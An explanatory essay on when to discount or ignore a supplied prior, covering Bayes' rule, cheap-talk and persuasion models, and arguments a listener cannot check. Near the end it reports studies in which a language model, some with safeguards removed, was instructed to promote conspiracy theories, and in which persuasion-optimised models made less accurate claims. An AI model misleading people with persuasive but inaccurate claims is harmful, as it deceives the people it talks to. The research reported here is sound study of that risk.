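# Manipulation-resistant priors: when to set aside an informed prior for a default

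## What it means to set an informed prior aside

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts from before considering the evidence at hand. People often take their priors from someone else, as when a juror relies on an expert witness or a regulator relies on the company whose drug is under review. Such a prior may reflect real knowledge, but the person who supplies it may also have chosen it for the effect it will have. A manipulation-resistant prior limits how much harm such a person can do. The simplest way to get one is to ignore the supplied prior and start from a neutral default, though this also discards whatever the other person knew.

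The problem has no agreed name. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have each come across some version of it, usually while working on something else, and their results need a little translation to apply here.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents two norms as the core of the theory. First, credences must behave as probabilities, so none is negative and they sum to 1 over all the possibilities. Second, a reasoner who learns something must reduce to zero their credence in every possibility the evidence rules out, then scale up the rest by a common factor.

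Bayes' rule is the arithmetic of that second norm, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

*Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) gives a calculation that shows how much the share of false discoveries depends on the prior odds. Suppose that one in ten of the treatments researchers test works, and that a trial detects a working treatment 80% of the time and wrongly flags a useless one 5% of the time. A positive result is then 16 times as probable for a working treatment as for a useless one, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, and 36% of the claimed discoveries are false. If a sponsor persuades everyone that half of such treatments work, that share appears to fall to about 6%,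 even though the data and error rates have not changed.

A prior need not be chosen before the data are seen. Spiegelhalter quotes the statistician Cox as saying that "Prior does not refer to time", but to a hypothetical situation in which one asks what the other evidence would support without the data. A manipulator can therefore look at the data and work backwards to the prior that gives the wanted answer. This isn't hard to do. Spiegelhalter describes a formula, due to Matthews, that starts from a trial's result and finds how sceptical a prior must be to make that result just unconvincing.

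Two people can also start from different probabilities without either knowing anything the other doesn't. For example, Ana and Ben both put 50% on a supplier delivering late. Ana starts at 50% for every supplier and hasn't looked at any evidence about this one. Ben started at one third, then found evidence in this supplier's records that doubled the odds from 1:2 to 1:1. A third person who starts at 20% has no reason to update on Ana's figure, because no evidence went into it. Ben's evidence should double her odds too, from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises her probability to 33%.

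Ben's figure is an informed prior (statisticians say "informative prior") because it reflects earlier information, while Ana's reflects only where she happened to begin. Philosophers disagree about whether reason determines where one ought to begin. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent starting point, and objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias. On either view, the listener has reason to give weight to someone else's prior because of the information it reflects. But the listener often hears only "50%" and cannot tell whether it came from a search, a habit or a motive.

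### Adopting, discounting and falling back

Here, the source is whoever supplies the prior, and a stated probability is manipulative if the source chose it for its effect on the receiver and not for its accuracy. A receiver who hears a manipulative probability, or fears that she has, can adopt it, discount it, or fall back on a default.

Deference principles in philosophy support adopting an informed prior. One of those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which treats one's future self as an expert: on the supposition that I will later have credence *x* in something, I should have credence *x* in it now. The same rule can be written for any expert. In a well-known counterexample, a woman eating spaghetti in March 1989 is nearly certain that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate, and so will have a low credence that it was spaghetti.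 She shouldn't lower her credence now to match. Deference makes sense only while the expert's opinion tracks the truth, and a motive to mislead can prevent that as thoroughly as forgetting can.

Discounting means giving the supplied prior only partial weight. If the reasoner would otherwise say 50% and the source says 90%, she settles on a number in between. Fallback means giving the supplied prior no weight, so she says 50%, as if the source had said nothing. Mathematically, fallback is discounting with a weight of zero, but the two differ in practice because only discounting requires her to form a view of the source.

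Fallback does require something to fall back on, and there are several candidates for the default prior.

The oldest default is an even spread of credence. Under the Principle of Indifference, a reasoner gives equal credence to possibilities that her evidence does not distinguish, such as one sixth to each face of an unfamiliar die, though the result can depend on how she divides up the possibilities. Medical statisticians often use a sceptical prior instead, which leans towards "no effect" and need not represent anyone's beliefs. Spiegelhalter describes one centred on zero, with only a small probability, say 5%, that the treatment works as well as the trial's designers hoped.

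A reasoner can also return to her own earlier view, if she has kept track of it. The essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights" from her credence "all things considered", and gives an example of why keeping track matters. Adam's view is 0.8, while Beatrice and Charlie independently reach 0.4. Beatrice averages her view with Adam's and reports 0.6. Charlie then averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, and also gets 0.6. The average of the three original views is 0.53, and Charlie's result is higher because he has counted Adam's view one and a half times. Finally, the reasoner can use expert consensus. For Spiegelhalter's "clinical" priors, researchers question as many specialists as they can find before a trial and combine the answers.

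### A report of 90%

A small model shows what each response costs. A claim is either true or false, and the reasoner's default is 50%. A source then tells her 90%. One source in five is manipulative and always says 90%, whatever the truth. The other four are honest and calibrated, meaning that of all the claims to which they give 90%, nine in ten are true. They say 90% in a fifth of cases. (For the default to be right on average, their other reports must average 40%.)

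Of every hundred reports, then, 20 come from manipulators who say 90%, and 16 from honest sources who say 90%, a fifth of the 80. So 20 of the 36 reports of 90%, or 56%, are manipulative. Those 20 tell her nothing, and leave the claim at 50%. The 16 honest ones are worth their face value. The right credence is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

$$0.44 \times 0.9 + 0.56 \times 0.5 \approx 0.68$$

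Had the source said anything other than 90%, she would have known it was honest and should have adopted the figure as it stood.

We can compare the responses by their squared error, the usual measure, which is the square of the gap between the credence and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the real chance is *c* and the reasoner says *q*, her expected squared error is $c(1-c) + (q-c)^2$. The first term is uncertainty that nobody with her information can avoid, and the second is the penalty for not saying *c*. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, split a decision-maker's losses in the same way, into what the data cannot reveal and what she loses by not using the data as well as she could.

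Adopting 90% therefore costs $(0.90-0.68)^2$, or 0.049, more than the right credence. Falling back costs $(0.50-0.68)^2$, or 0.032 more.

| Response to "90%" | Credence | Expected error, honest source | Expected error, manipulative source | Average cost above the right credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.410 | 0.049 |
| Discount correctly | 0.68 | 0.139 | 0.282 | 0 |
| Fall back | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.032 |

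The middle columns show the trade-off. A manipulator adds 0.16 to the error of a reasoner who adopts the report, and nothing if she falls back. Manipulation resistance is a limit on this kind of harm, and here falling back prevents it entirely. But when the source is honest, falling back leaves her with an error of 0.250 instead of 0.090, so she loses 0.16 in accuracy in exchange for the protection. Correct discounting allows about a fifth of the harm that adopting the report does, and loses a bit less than a third as much accuracy as falling back.

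None of this depends much on the particular numbers. Write *d* for the default, *r* for the report and *m* for the share of such reports that are manipulative. The right credence is $(1-m)r + md$, and the extra costs are

$$\text{adopting: } m^2(r-d)^2 \qquad \text{falling back: } (1-m)^2(r-d)^2$$

So fallback beats adoption exactly when *m* is more than one half. The size of the gap between report and default drops out of the comparison. Correct discounting costs nothing extra, by construction, and so is never worse than either. (The "half" does belong to squared error. A logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes harder, would put the threshold in this example at about 42%. Correct discounting would still come out best.)

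The quantity *m* is the share of manipulators among sources who make this report, so it depends on how often honest sources make it too. It is easy to confuse with the share of manipulators among all sources, which is 20% here. If honest sources said 90% in half of all cases, a third of such reports would be manipulative and the right credence would be 77%. If they said it in one case in twenty, 83% would be manipulative and the right credence would be 57%. With one manipulator in five, the more-than-half rule favours fallback over adoption once honest sources make the report in fewer than a quarter of cases.

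*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives the general form of this model, though its purpose is to find out when people who seem to break Bayes' rule are in fact following it while doubting what they hear. The reasoner gives probability τ to the source working as advertised and the rest to some other process, such as a strategic sender who makes the same report whatever the truth. Her final belief is a weighted average of what she would believe in each case, and the weight on the honest case is τ revised in the light of the report. In the 90% example, τ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.44 when the report arrives. Noor and Yang illustrate the fall with text messages that ask for money. Such a message from a relative makes one worry about the relative, but from an acquaintance it suggests a scam, because a genuine request was so improbable to begin with.

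They also conclude that someone who doubts a source but accepts their other axioms should consider more ways the report could have come about, and then update by Bayes' rule as usual. On that view, she should discount a report she distrusts, and giving it zero weight is a special case for reports that honest sources never make.

### What could justify fallback

Discounting a report can be better than ignoring it even if the discount is inaccurate. If the reasoner gives the report a weight *w* where the right weight is $1-m$, her extra loss is $(w-(1-m))^2(r-d)^2$. This is less than the loss from falling back on the default as long as *w* is above zero and below twice the right weight. In the example, the right weight is 0.44, so any weight between zero and 0.89 is better than ignoring the report. Someone who splits the difference between the default and the report and says 70% loses about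 0.0005, and even someone who says 85% does slightly better than someone who ignores the report. The margin for error becomes small only when nearly all such reports are manipulative. If the right weight is 0.05, for example, a weight of 0.15 is worse than ignoring the report.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, recall a general theorem of Good's from 1967. If a reasoner measures expected loss by her own prior, her best decision always takes account of all the information she has. By that measure, ignoring a report can at best do as well as using it properly. A good reason to fall back on a default must therefore come from something the 90% example took for granted, and there are at least four candidates.

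A decision-maker may not know the share of manipulators, or even have a probability for it. Grünwald and Halpern imagine a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She knows how common each disease is but not how either relates to the patient's address. If she can't rule out any relationship and won't assign probabilities to them, ignoring the address gives her the best worst-case guarantee. The argument is fragile because, once she knows part of the relationship, the best policy depends on what kind of adversary she assumes she faces.

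A manipulator may be able to exploit the way the receiver judges sources. In Noor and Yang's model, a strategic sender announces exactly what a truthful one would, in order to pass for one, and the receiver's trust stays fixed whatever the announcement. A real manipulator can also find out what earns trust and provide it, and so partly control how much weight the receiver gives him.

The manipulator may adapt. Frankel and Kartik study a similar problem with data instead of priors. A search engine, for example, might estimate the quality of websites from features that the owners can inflate, and some owners are better at inflating them than others. The more weight the search engine puts on the features, the more the owners inflate them. In their worked example, the weight that was right for honest data, scaled to 1, does no better than ignoring the data once the owners respond. If the search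 engine keeps re-estimating the weight until it fits the owners' behaviour, the weight settles at about 0.68.

Finally, a fixed rule changes incentives. A source who knows in advance that a report will count for little has less reason to distort it, but only someone who can commit to the rule beforehand gets this benefit. At a weight of zero, the owners in Frankel and Kartik's model stop inflating and the data become perfectly truthful, but the search engine has committed not to use them, so the benefit is not an argument for fallback. The best weight to commit to in the worked example is about 0.59. Their formula gives an expected loss of 0.29 at that weight, compared with 0.32 at the re-estimated weight and 1 for ignoring the data.

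## An adviser with an interest in the answer

Most interested advisers fall between the two types of source in the 90% example, the honest one and the manipulator who said the same thing whatever the truth. A department head who asks for a budget knows roughly what the project needs and would like somewhat more. The person who holds the money knows this about him but still has to decide how much of what he says to believe.

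Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. They usually consider reports of facts to a receiver whose own prior is not in dispute. Their results apply with little change to a probability reported by an interested party, since that is also a message.

### Messages that cost nothing

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its textbook version there is an unknown number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the adviser sees it. He sends a message and the receiver then chooses an action *a*. We can think of *t* as the right amount to spend on a public project, an interpretation that Sobel (2007) offers in *Signaling Games*. The receiver wants to spend exactly *t*. The adviser wants *t + b*, where *b* is his bias, and both of them know *b*. Their losses are

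$$\text{receiver: } (a-t)^2 \qquad \text{adviser: } (a-t-b)^2$$

Neither loss depends on the message itself, which is why economists call this "cheap talk".

Complete honesty cannot last here, because if the receiver believed every figure, the adviser would add *b* to it. She would learn to subtract *b*, he would then add *2b*, and so on. Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes *Cheap Talk* give an example with four possible states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, and a bias of 3/16. An adviser who truthfully reports 0 gets an action 3/16 below the one he wants. If he reports ¼ instead, he gets an action only 1/16 above it, so he lies. With a bias of 1/8 or less he would tell the truth, because the smallest lie would overshoot by at least as much as the truth falls short. When *t* can take any value, there is always a smaller lie, so full honesty fails for any positive bias.

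An equilibrium in this game is a pair of habits, one for choosing messages and one for responding to them, such that neither person gains by changing alone. The receiver ignoring every message is always part of one equilibrium. If she will spend ½ whatever he says, he has no reason to let his message depend on *t*, and if it doesn't depend on *t*, she is right to ignore it. Economists call this the "babbling" equilibrium, and Sobel points out that it exists even when the two have identical interests. So a receiver whose best response to an adviser is the fallback can't conclude that he knows nothing useful, since they may just be stuck in this equilibrium.

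If the bias is small enough, they can do better with vague messages. The adviser says only which of several intervals contains *t*, and the receiver spends the midpoint of that interval. For this to hold together, an adviser who sees a value exactly on the border between two intervals must not care which one he names, so his ideal action has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. Writing the borders as $t_0, t_1, t_2$ and so on, that condition becomes

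$$t_{n+1} - t_n = (t_n - t_{n-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With two intervals, the lower one has width ½ − 2*b*, which is positive only if *b* is below ¼. Once the bias reaches ¼, even an adviser who sees *t* = 0 would be at least as happy with spending of ½ as with spending of 0. He therefore can't credibly say "low", and the only equilibrium left is one in which his advice is ignored.

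When *b* = 0.05, at most three intervals fit, with borders at 0.133 and 0.467. The receiver spends 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733, depending on which interval he names. Her expected loss is the variance that remains after the message, about 0.016. If she ignores him, it is 0.083, so his vague message removes about four-fifths of the loss.

The intervals also differ in width. A report of "low" places *t* within a range 0.13 wide, while "high" places it within a range 0.53 wide. A receiver can therefore treat a report against the adviser's interest as fairly exact, but should treat one that favours it as much less precise.

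The table extends the calculation to other biases. The last column is for a receiver who commits in advance to spending whatever the adviser asks for, up to the maximum of 1.

| Bias | Most intervals that fit | Receiver's loss with those messages | Receiver's loss if bound to do as he asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
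| 0.25 | 1 (ignoring) | 0.083 | 0.052 |

At every bias in the table, she would do better to let the adviser decide than to listen to him and decide for herself. Letting him decide is also better than ignoring him until the bias is nearly a third. But she has to commit to it. If she can change her mind after hearing his figure, she will subtract the bias, he will foresee this, and he will again tell her only which interval the true value lies in. This hurts the adviser too. His expected loss is always hers plus *b*², so he also prefers the equilibrium with the most intervals, and would do better still if he could commit to telling the truth.

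(The mathematics has had one repair. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

### Which equilibrium to expect

At a bias of 0.05, the theory so far allows equilibria in which the receiver ignores the adviser, the adviser reports one of two intervals, or the adviser reports one of three. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, give a reason to expect the one with three intervals. They suppose a small chance that the adviser simply tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver simply believes what she hears.

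An adviser who sees *t* = 0 wants spending of 0.05. A receiver who ignores him spends 0.5, and he would much prefer her to know the truth and spend nothing. Once a few people take low figures literally, he can move her closer to that, and the equilibrium in which she ignores him breaks down. As the two chances shrink towards zero, the only equilibria that survive are those in which an adviser at *t* = 0 does not want her to learn the truth. (The argument also assumes that advisers who see higher values never send lower messages.) The equilibrium with two intervals fails this test, and the one with three passes. Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007) describe another route to the same result, in which lying carries a slight penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) studies games of that kind.

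In a 2006 laboratory experiment on the costless-message game, Cai and Wang found that senders revealed more information than the most informative equilibrium predicts. If advisers outside the laboratory behave the same way, a receiver who discounts their advice as heavily as the theory implies is discounting it too much, and one who ignores it loses more than the table indicates.

None of this helps with an adviser who wants the same thing whatever the truth is. A job applicant wants the highest possible wage whatever his ability. If one message brought a higher wage than another, every applicant would send it, so it would carry no information. The same goes for a source who only wants the receiver's probability to be as high as possible. If the receiver knows this, she loses nothing by ignoring his figure.

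She may still learn something from his comparisons. Wolitzky describes an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two products who wants to sell one and doesn't mind which. Praise for either product alone would be worthless, but he has no reason to lie about which is better. If he names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from a half to two-thirds, and buyer and seller both gain. This result is fragile, because if he earns slightly more on one product, he will be tempted to name that one every time. Wolitzky raises this doubt about all models in which the adviser's wishes don't depend on the truth.

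### The prosecutor's inquiry

An adviser has more power if he can choose what evidence to generate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor and a judge who agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge minds wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as probable as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions. He can't lie, because the law makes him report the full outcome of any inquiry he runs. But he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness.

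The judge would acquit everyone if there were no inquiry, and would convict 30% of defendants if the inquiry were perfect. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best inquiry implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the inquiry works, so she gives an implicated defendant a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, but an inquiry that implicated very slightly fewer innocent defendants would remove the tie.

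She is right about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which makes 70 in 100. If she had refused to hear any evidence and acquitted everyone, she would also have been right 70 times in 100.

The judge updates correctly. But evidence improves her decision only if it leads her to an action she then strictly prefers to the one she would have taken without it, and the prosecutor has no reason to provide evidence that good. If implicated defendants were 60% likely to be guilty, he could redesign the inquiry to implicate a few more innocent people and she would still convict. He keeps going until she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. The expected squared error of her beliefs falls from 0.21 to 0.15, but her verdicts are no more likely to be correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that, apart from some knife-edge cases,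 whenever the best design for the sender leaves the receiver uncertain, it leaves her indifferent between two actions.

At least she does no worse than if she had ignored the prosecutor. Under Bayes' rule, her beliefs after the inquiry must average out to her belief before it. Her estimate is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, which averages to her original 30%. The prosecutor can choose an inquiry that spreads out her beliefs, but not one that shifts their average.

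This protection depends on the 30% being right. If he could also persuade her that 40% of defendants are guilty, an inquiry that implicated two-thirds of the innocent would be enough to make her convict. She would convict about 77 of every 100 defendants and reach the right verdict for only 53 of the 100. A judge can listen to a prosecutor's evidence without harm if her prior is accurate, but if she takes her prior from him as well, she may do much worse than if she had never listened.

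She could also do much better than 70 if she could commit to a stricter standard. If she announces that she will convict only when guilt is at least 90% probable, and the prosecutor believes her, his best inquiry implicates the 30 guilty defendants and about three innocent ones, and she is right 97 times in 100. She never has to ignore useful evidence, because the prosecutor stops bringing her weak cases. The difficulty, as with the biased adviser, is that she would still want to convict a defendant who is 60% likely to be guilty, and a prosecutor who expects her to give in will go back to his old design.

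The model assumes that the prosecutor can't hide a result he dislikes. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for criminal trials by pointing to *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also show that the outcome is the same if he can withhold results, as long as the judge knows which inquiry he ran and can verify whatever he reports. This is because she will draw conclusions from his silence.

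### Silence from someone who could speak

The argument about silence goes back to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Sobel illustrates the setting with a pianist. Given a piano, she can play her best and prove that she is at least that good, but she can't prove that she is no better, since she might be holding back. The argument depends on her being able to back up a favourable claim but not fake one.

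Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality, can prove it, and wants the buyer to think it is as high as possible. He may stay silent but may not lie. If the buyer treated silence as no information, she would guess the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove it. The remaining silent sellers would have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a seller with a 3 would prove it too. The average would then fall to 1.5, and a seller with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosing, so the buyer should read silence as a 1.

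A default protects a buyer from what a seller says, but it works badly when the seller can also choose to say nothing. If she returns to her default of 3 whenever she hears nothing, sellers can manipulate her by keeping quiet about anything below 3. When they hide 1s and 2s, her average squared error is 2.5, compared with 0.25 if she had guessed 1.5.

The argument requires the buyer to know that the seller has proof and could show it. Suppose half of all sellers, whatever their quality, have no proof. Sellers with a 3 or more disclose if they can, while those with a 1 or a 2 hide among the sellers who have no proof, so the buyer's best guess on hearing nothing is about 2.6. This is a case for discounting, and the size of the discount depends on how many sellers lack proof. Sobel adds the condition that both sides rank the possible facts in the same order. If the buyer can't tell which facts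 the seller would want to show, she doesn't know what he is hiding by staying silent.

Real receivers tend not to infer enough from silence. In an experiment published in 2021, Jin, Luca and Martin found that senders disclosed good news and held back worse news, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough when they heard nothing. Senders with worse news therefore gain by withholding it, and the chain of disclosures stops partway. The buyer who falls back on 3 makes a similar mistake, and an experimenter who saw only her guess could not easily tell whether she was trusting or cautious.

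Leung (2026), in *Memory Manipulation*, applies similar reasoning to a persuader who makes favourable memories easier to recall, as a nostalgic advertisement might. Suppose a person has one memory bearing on a claim, and such memories point the right way 80% of the time. Because of the persuader, she has a 90% chance of recalling it if it is favourable and only a 30% chance if it is not. She knows all of this and initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. If nothing comes to mind, she should lower that to about 28%, because she would probably have recalled a favourable memory. Averaged over everything that might happen, her belief stays at 50%, as the judge's stayed at 30%. The manipulation can still do harm. Leung finds that it backfires on people with few memories but works on people with many, who can end up nearly certain of something false. He also makes the strong assumption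 that the person knows how far the persuader has tilted her recall.

### Receivers who only partly trust the sender

In the models discussed so far, the receiver knows what her adviser wants and what he can do. In several more recent models, she is unsure whether he is following the rules.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a central bank whose report helps a firm decide how much to invest. With some probability the bank follows its official method. Otherwise it releases whatever message the country's leader wants, and the firm cannot tell which has happened.

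We can put the prosecutor in the same position. Suppose there is an 80% chance that his investigators carry out the inquiry as designed, and a 20% chance that they implicate the defendant regardless. The judge allows for this, so the prosecutor compensates with a more rigorous design, which implicates two in seven innocent defendants instead of three in seven. She still convicts 60% of defendants. He can keep compensating until the chance of a proper inquiry falls to four in seven, or 57%. Below that, corrupt inquiries alone implicate so many innocent people that no design can bring an implicated defendant's chance of guilt up to 50%, and the judge acquits everyone.

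Lowering the judge's trust therefore has no effect on the verdicts over a wide range. Once her trust drops past the threshold, she switches to complete fallback and stops convicting anyone. Her accuracy is 70% throughout, because the prosecutor had already designed his evidence so that using it would not make her more accurate.

In Noor and Yang's model, how far a report changes the receiver's trust in its source depends partly on what she believed beforehand. Suppose two people each give a source a 50% chance of being honest. An honest source says "true" 90% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, and a dishonest one always says "true". One person starts out 80% confident in the claim and the other 20%. After hearing "true", the first gives the source a 43% chance of being honest and the second gives it 21%. Both followed Bayes' rule, but the first thought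 an honest source was more likely to say "true" because she already leaned towards the claim. Noor and Yang show that a form of confirmation bias arises in this way without any error in reasoning. Two people can therefore disagree about how much to discount a source solely because they have different priors about the claim.

Incomplete trust seems common. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the process that produced their information.

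A simpler rule is to fix the discount in advance. In Brown and Nadendla (2020), *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State*, the receiver gives the sender's stated belief a fixed weight and her own prior the rest. The sender has better information and wants her to pick the best option, but may still misreport. Suppose the receiver starts at 50% and gives the message half the weight. A sender who believes 70%, and wants her to believe it too, has to say 90%.

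This sender has a motive to exaggerate only because the receiver partly discounts the message. If she trusted the sender fully, there would be no reason to exaggerate, and if she didn't trust the sender at all, no message would make any difference. If she later finds out that the sender's real belief was 70%, she might well conclude that she had been right to be suspicious.

In the model, trust also changes with experience. After each decision, the receiver compares what she got with what she would have got by relying on her prior, and adjusts α accordingly. This test is sensible over many decisions, but after only a few she can end up punishing a sender for bad luck. If α drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the same sender has to say 100% to bring her to 70%, and if it drops any further, nothing he says will get her there.

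## Arguments the listener cannot check

A receiver who sees how her decisions turn out can gradually learn how far to trust a sender. But on many questions she never sees a result, and has only the argument and her own sense of whether it is convincing. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander relied on that sense when he was young, and in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* he explains why he stopped trusting it in one field.

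He had read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory about the ancient world, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and thought those obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other pseudohistorians, who all seemed to have an unanswerable case for theories that excluded one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now offers him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was quite different from the standard account, he will agree that it makes sense but not change his mind.

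### How much a convincing argument is worth

Alexander says this is the correct Bayesian response, because if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence either way.

Suppose a listener gives a surprising claim a 5% chance of being true. Among claims of this sort, true ones reach her with an argument she finds convincing 90% of the time, and false ones 80% of the time. A convincing argument is then only 1.125 times as probable if the claim is true, so her odds become

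$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.90}{0.80}\approx 0.059$$

which is a credence of about 5.6%. It would take 25 such arguments to bring her to 50%, and they would have to be independent, which arguments for the same theory seldom are.

Strictly speaking, she should update a little, because Alexander's "not at all" is right only if the two rates are equal, which would be a coincidence. But she loses little by ignoring arguments when the rates are close, as the table shows. It keeps the rate for true claims at 90% and varies the rate for false ones. The last column gives the share of her expected squared error that she could have removed by listening and updating correctly.

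| False claims that convince her | Credence after a convincing argument | Credence after an unconvincing one | Error that listening would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0% | 5.0% | none |
| 80% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 1.0% | 3% |
| 20% | 19% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% | 41% |

In the 80% row, fallback loses the listener almost nothing. It also protects her from a much larger mistake, since a listener who moved to 90% whenever an argument convinced her would be badly wrong nearly every time. In the bottom row, the same policy gives up two-fifths of what she could have gained.

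Alexander's rule leaves out the effect of an unconvincing argument, which the third column shows. In the 80% row, an unconvincing argument halves the listener's odds, while a convincing one raises them by only an eighth. The economist Bryan Caplan argues more generally, on the website Econlib, that someone who reads an article in favour of a claim should ask whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than she expected, and lower her credence if it is weaker. He adds that a brilliant friend's bad defence of a view counts against that view.

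Several of Caplan's readers objected that people rarely present the best case for what they believe. They often argue to please their allies, and many pick a side for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. If so, bad arguments are about as common for true claims as for false ones, and the likelihood ratio for a bad argument is also close to one. Another reader pointed out that under Caplan's rule the cleverest people would be the least able to persuade him, because he expects so much of them.

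### When convincingness is uninformative

Alexander's experience with the pseudohistorians bears on only one of the two rates. Say he read five rival theories and all five convinced him. At most one was true, so at least four false theories convinced him out of four. He learned nothing about how often true theories would do so. Fortunately he hardly needs to know, because that rate can't exceed 100%. If false claims convince him 80% of the time, a convincing argument can multiply his odds by at most 1.25, and a credence of 5% can rise to at most 6.2%. (Four out of four is a small sample. With a rate of only one half, it would still happen one time in sixteen.)

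His test works for anyone who suspects she is gullible about a subject. She reads several theories that can't all be true and notices how many convince her, even if she doesn't know which one is true.

Selection can push the ratio towards one even for a listener with fairly good judgement. Suppose an argument for a true claim has a 30% chance of convincing her, and an argument for a false one has a 10% chance. If she met arguments at random, a convincing one would triple her odds that the claim is true. But suppose twenty people argue for each claim, and she hears only the best argument. It will convince her 99.9% of the time if the claim is true and 88% of the time if it is false. The ratio drops from 3 to 1.14, even though she judges each argument as well as before.

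In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, also titled *Epistemic learned helplessness*, one commenter suggests that unorthodox positions so often seem to have the better arguments because of selection. People dismiss unorthodox positions with weak arguments, so few others hear of them, and many would-be contrarians give up before they start. Another commenter suggests that defenders of orthodoxy are also badly prepared. He believes in plate tectonics but has never looked up the evidence, so he might well lose a debate to someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking and has probably looked it up.

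A third commenter adds that a person known to be persuadable attracts people who want to persuade her, so her ratio depends on her own policy. Website owners responded to search engines in a similar way, inflating whatever features the engines rewarded. A reputation for being hard to persuade may improve the quality of the arguments she hears.

### Measurements of persuasiveness and accuracy

The 90% and 80% in the example are invented, but experiments have produced figures like them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. The participants accepted 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, a ratio of 1.15, which would raise a credence of 5% to 5.7%. These were mostly short statements rather than arguments, and the listeners could not look anything up.

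In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. The model raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it, both with its safeguards removed and in its ordinary version. For these participants, the size of a change in belief was therefore almost no guide to whether the change was towards the truth. But the model became far worse at promoting the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, because much of its power to mislead had come from claims that someone could in principle have checked.

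A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that when training or instructions made language models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The study measured how far 19 models shifted the opinions of 76,977 people on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changes to the instructions by as much as 27%. This suggests that a listener should give less weight to being convinced when she knows that someone has optimised the speaker to convince her. It doesn't show that the more convincing of two arguments is usually the false one, because the study compared ways of preparing a persuader.

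### One's own view or the experts' view

Alexander describes his policy in two ways that are not equivalent. He says he should "stick with my prior", and he says he accepts what the professors think. If an argument carries no information, the listener should keep the view she had before hearing it, and the argument gives her no reason to adopt anyone else's.

A listener who defers to experts must also assume that their opinions are more accurate than her own impressions. Suppose archaeologists reject 95% of the false theories in their field and 20% of the true ones. Their rejection of a theory then multiplies the odds that it is true by about 0.21. A reader who started at 30% should fall to 8%, and one who started at 5% should fall to 1%.

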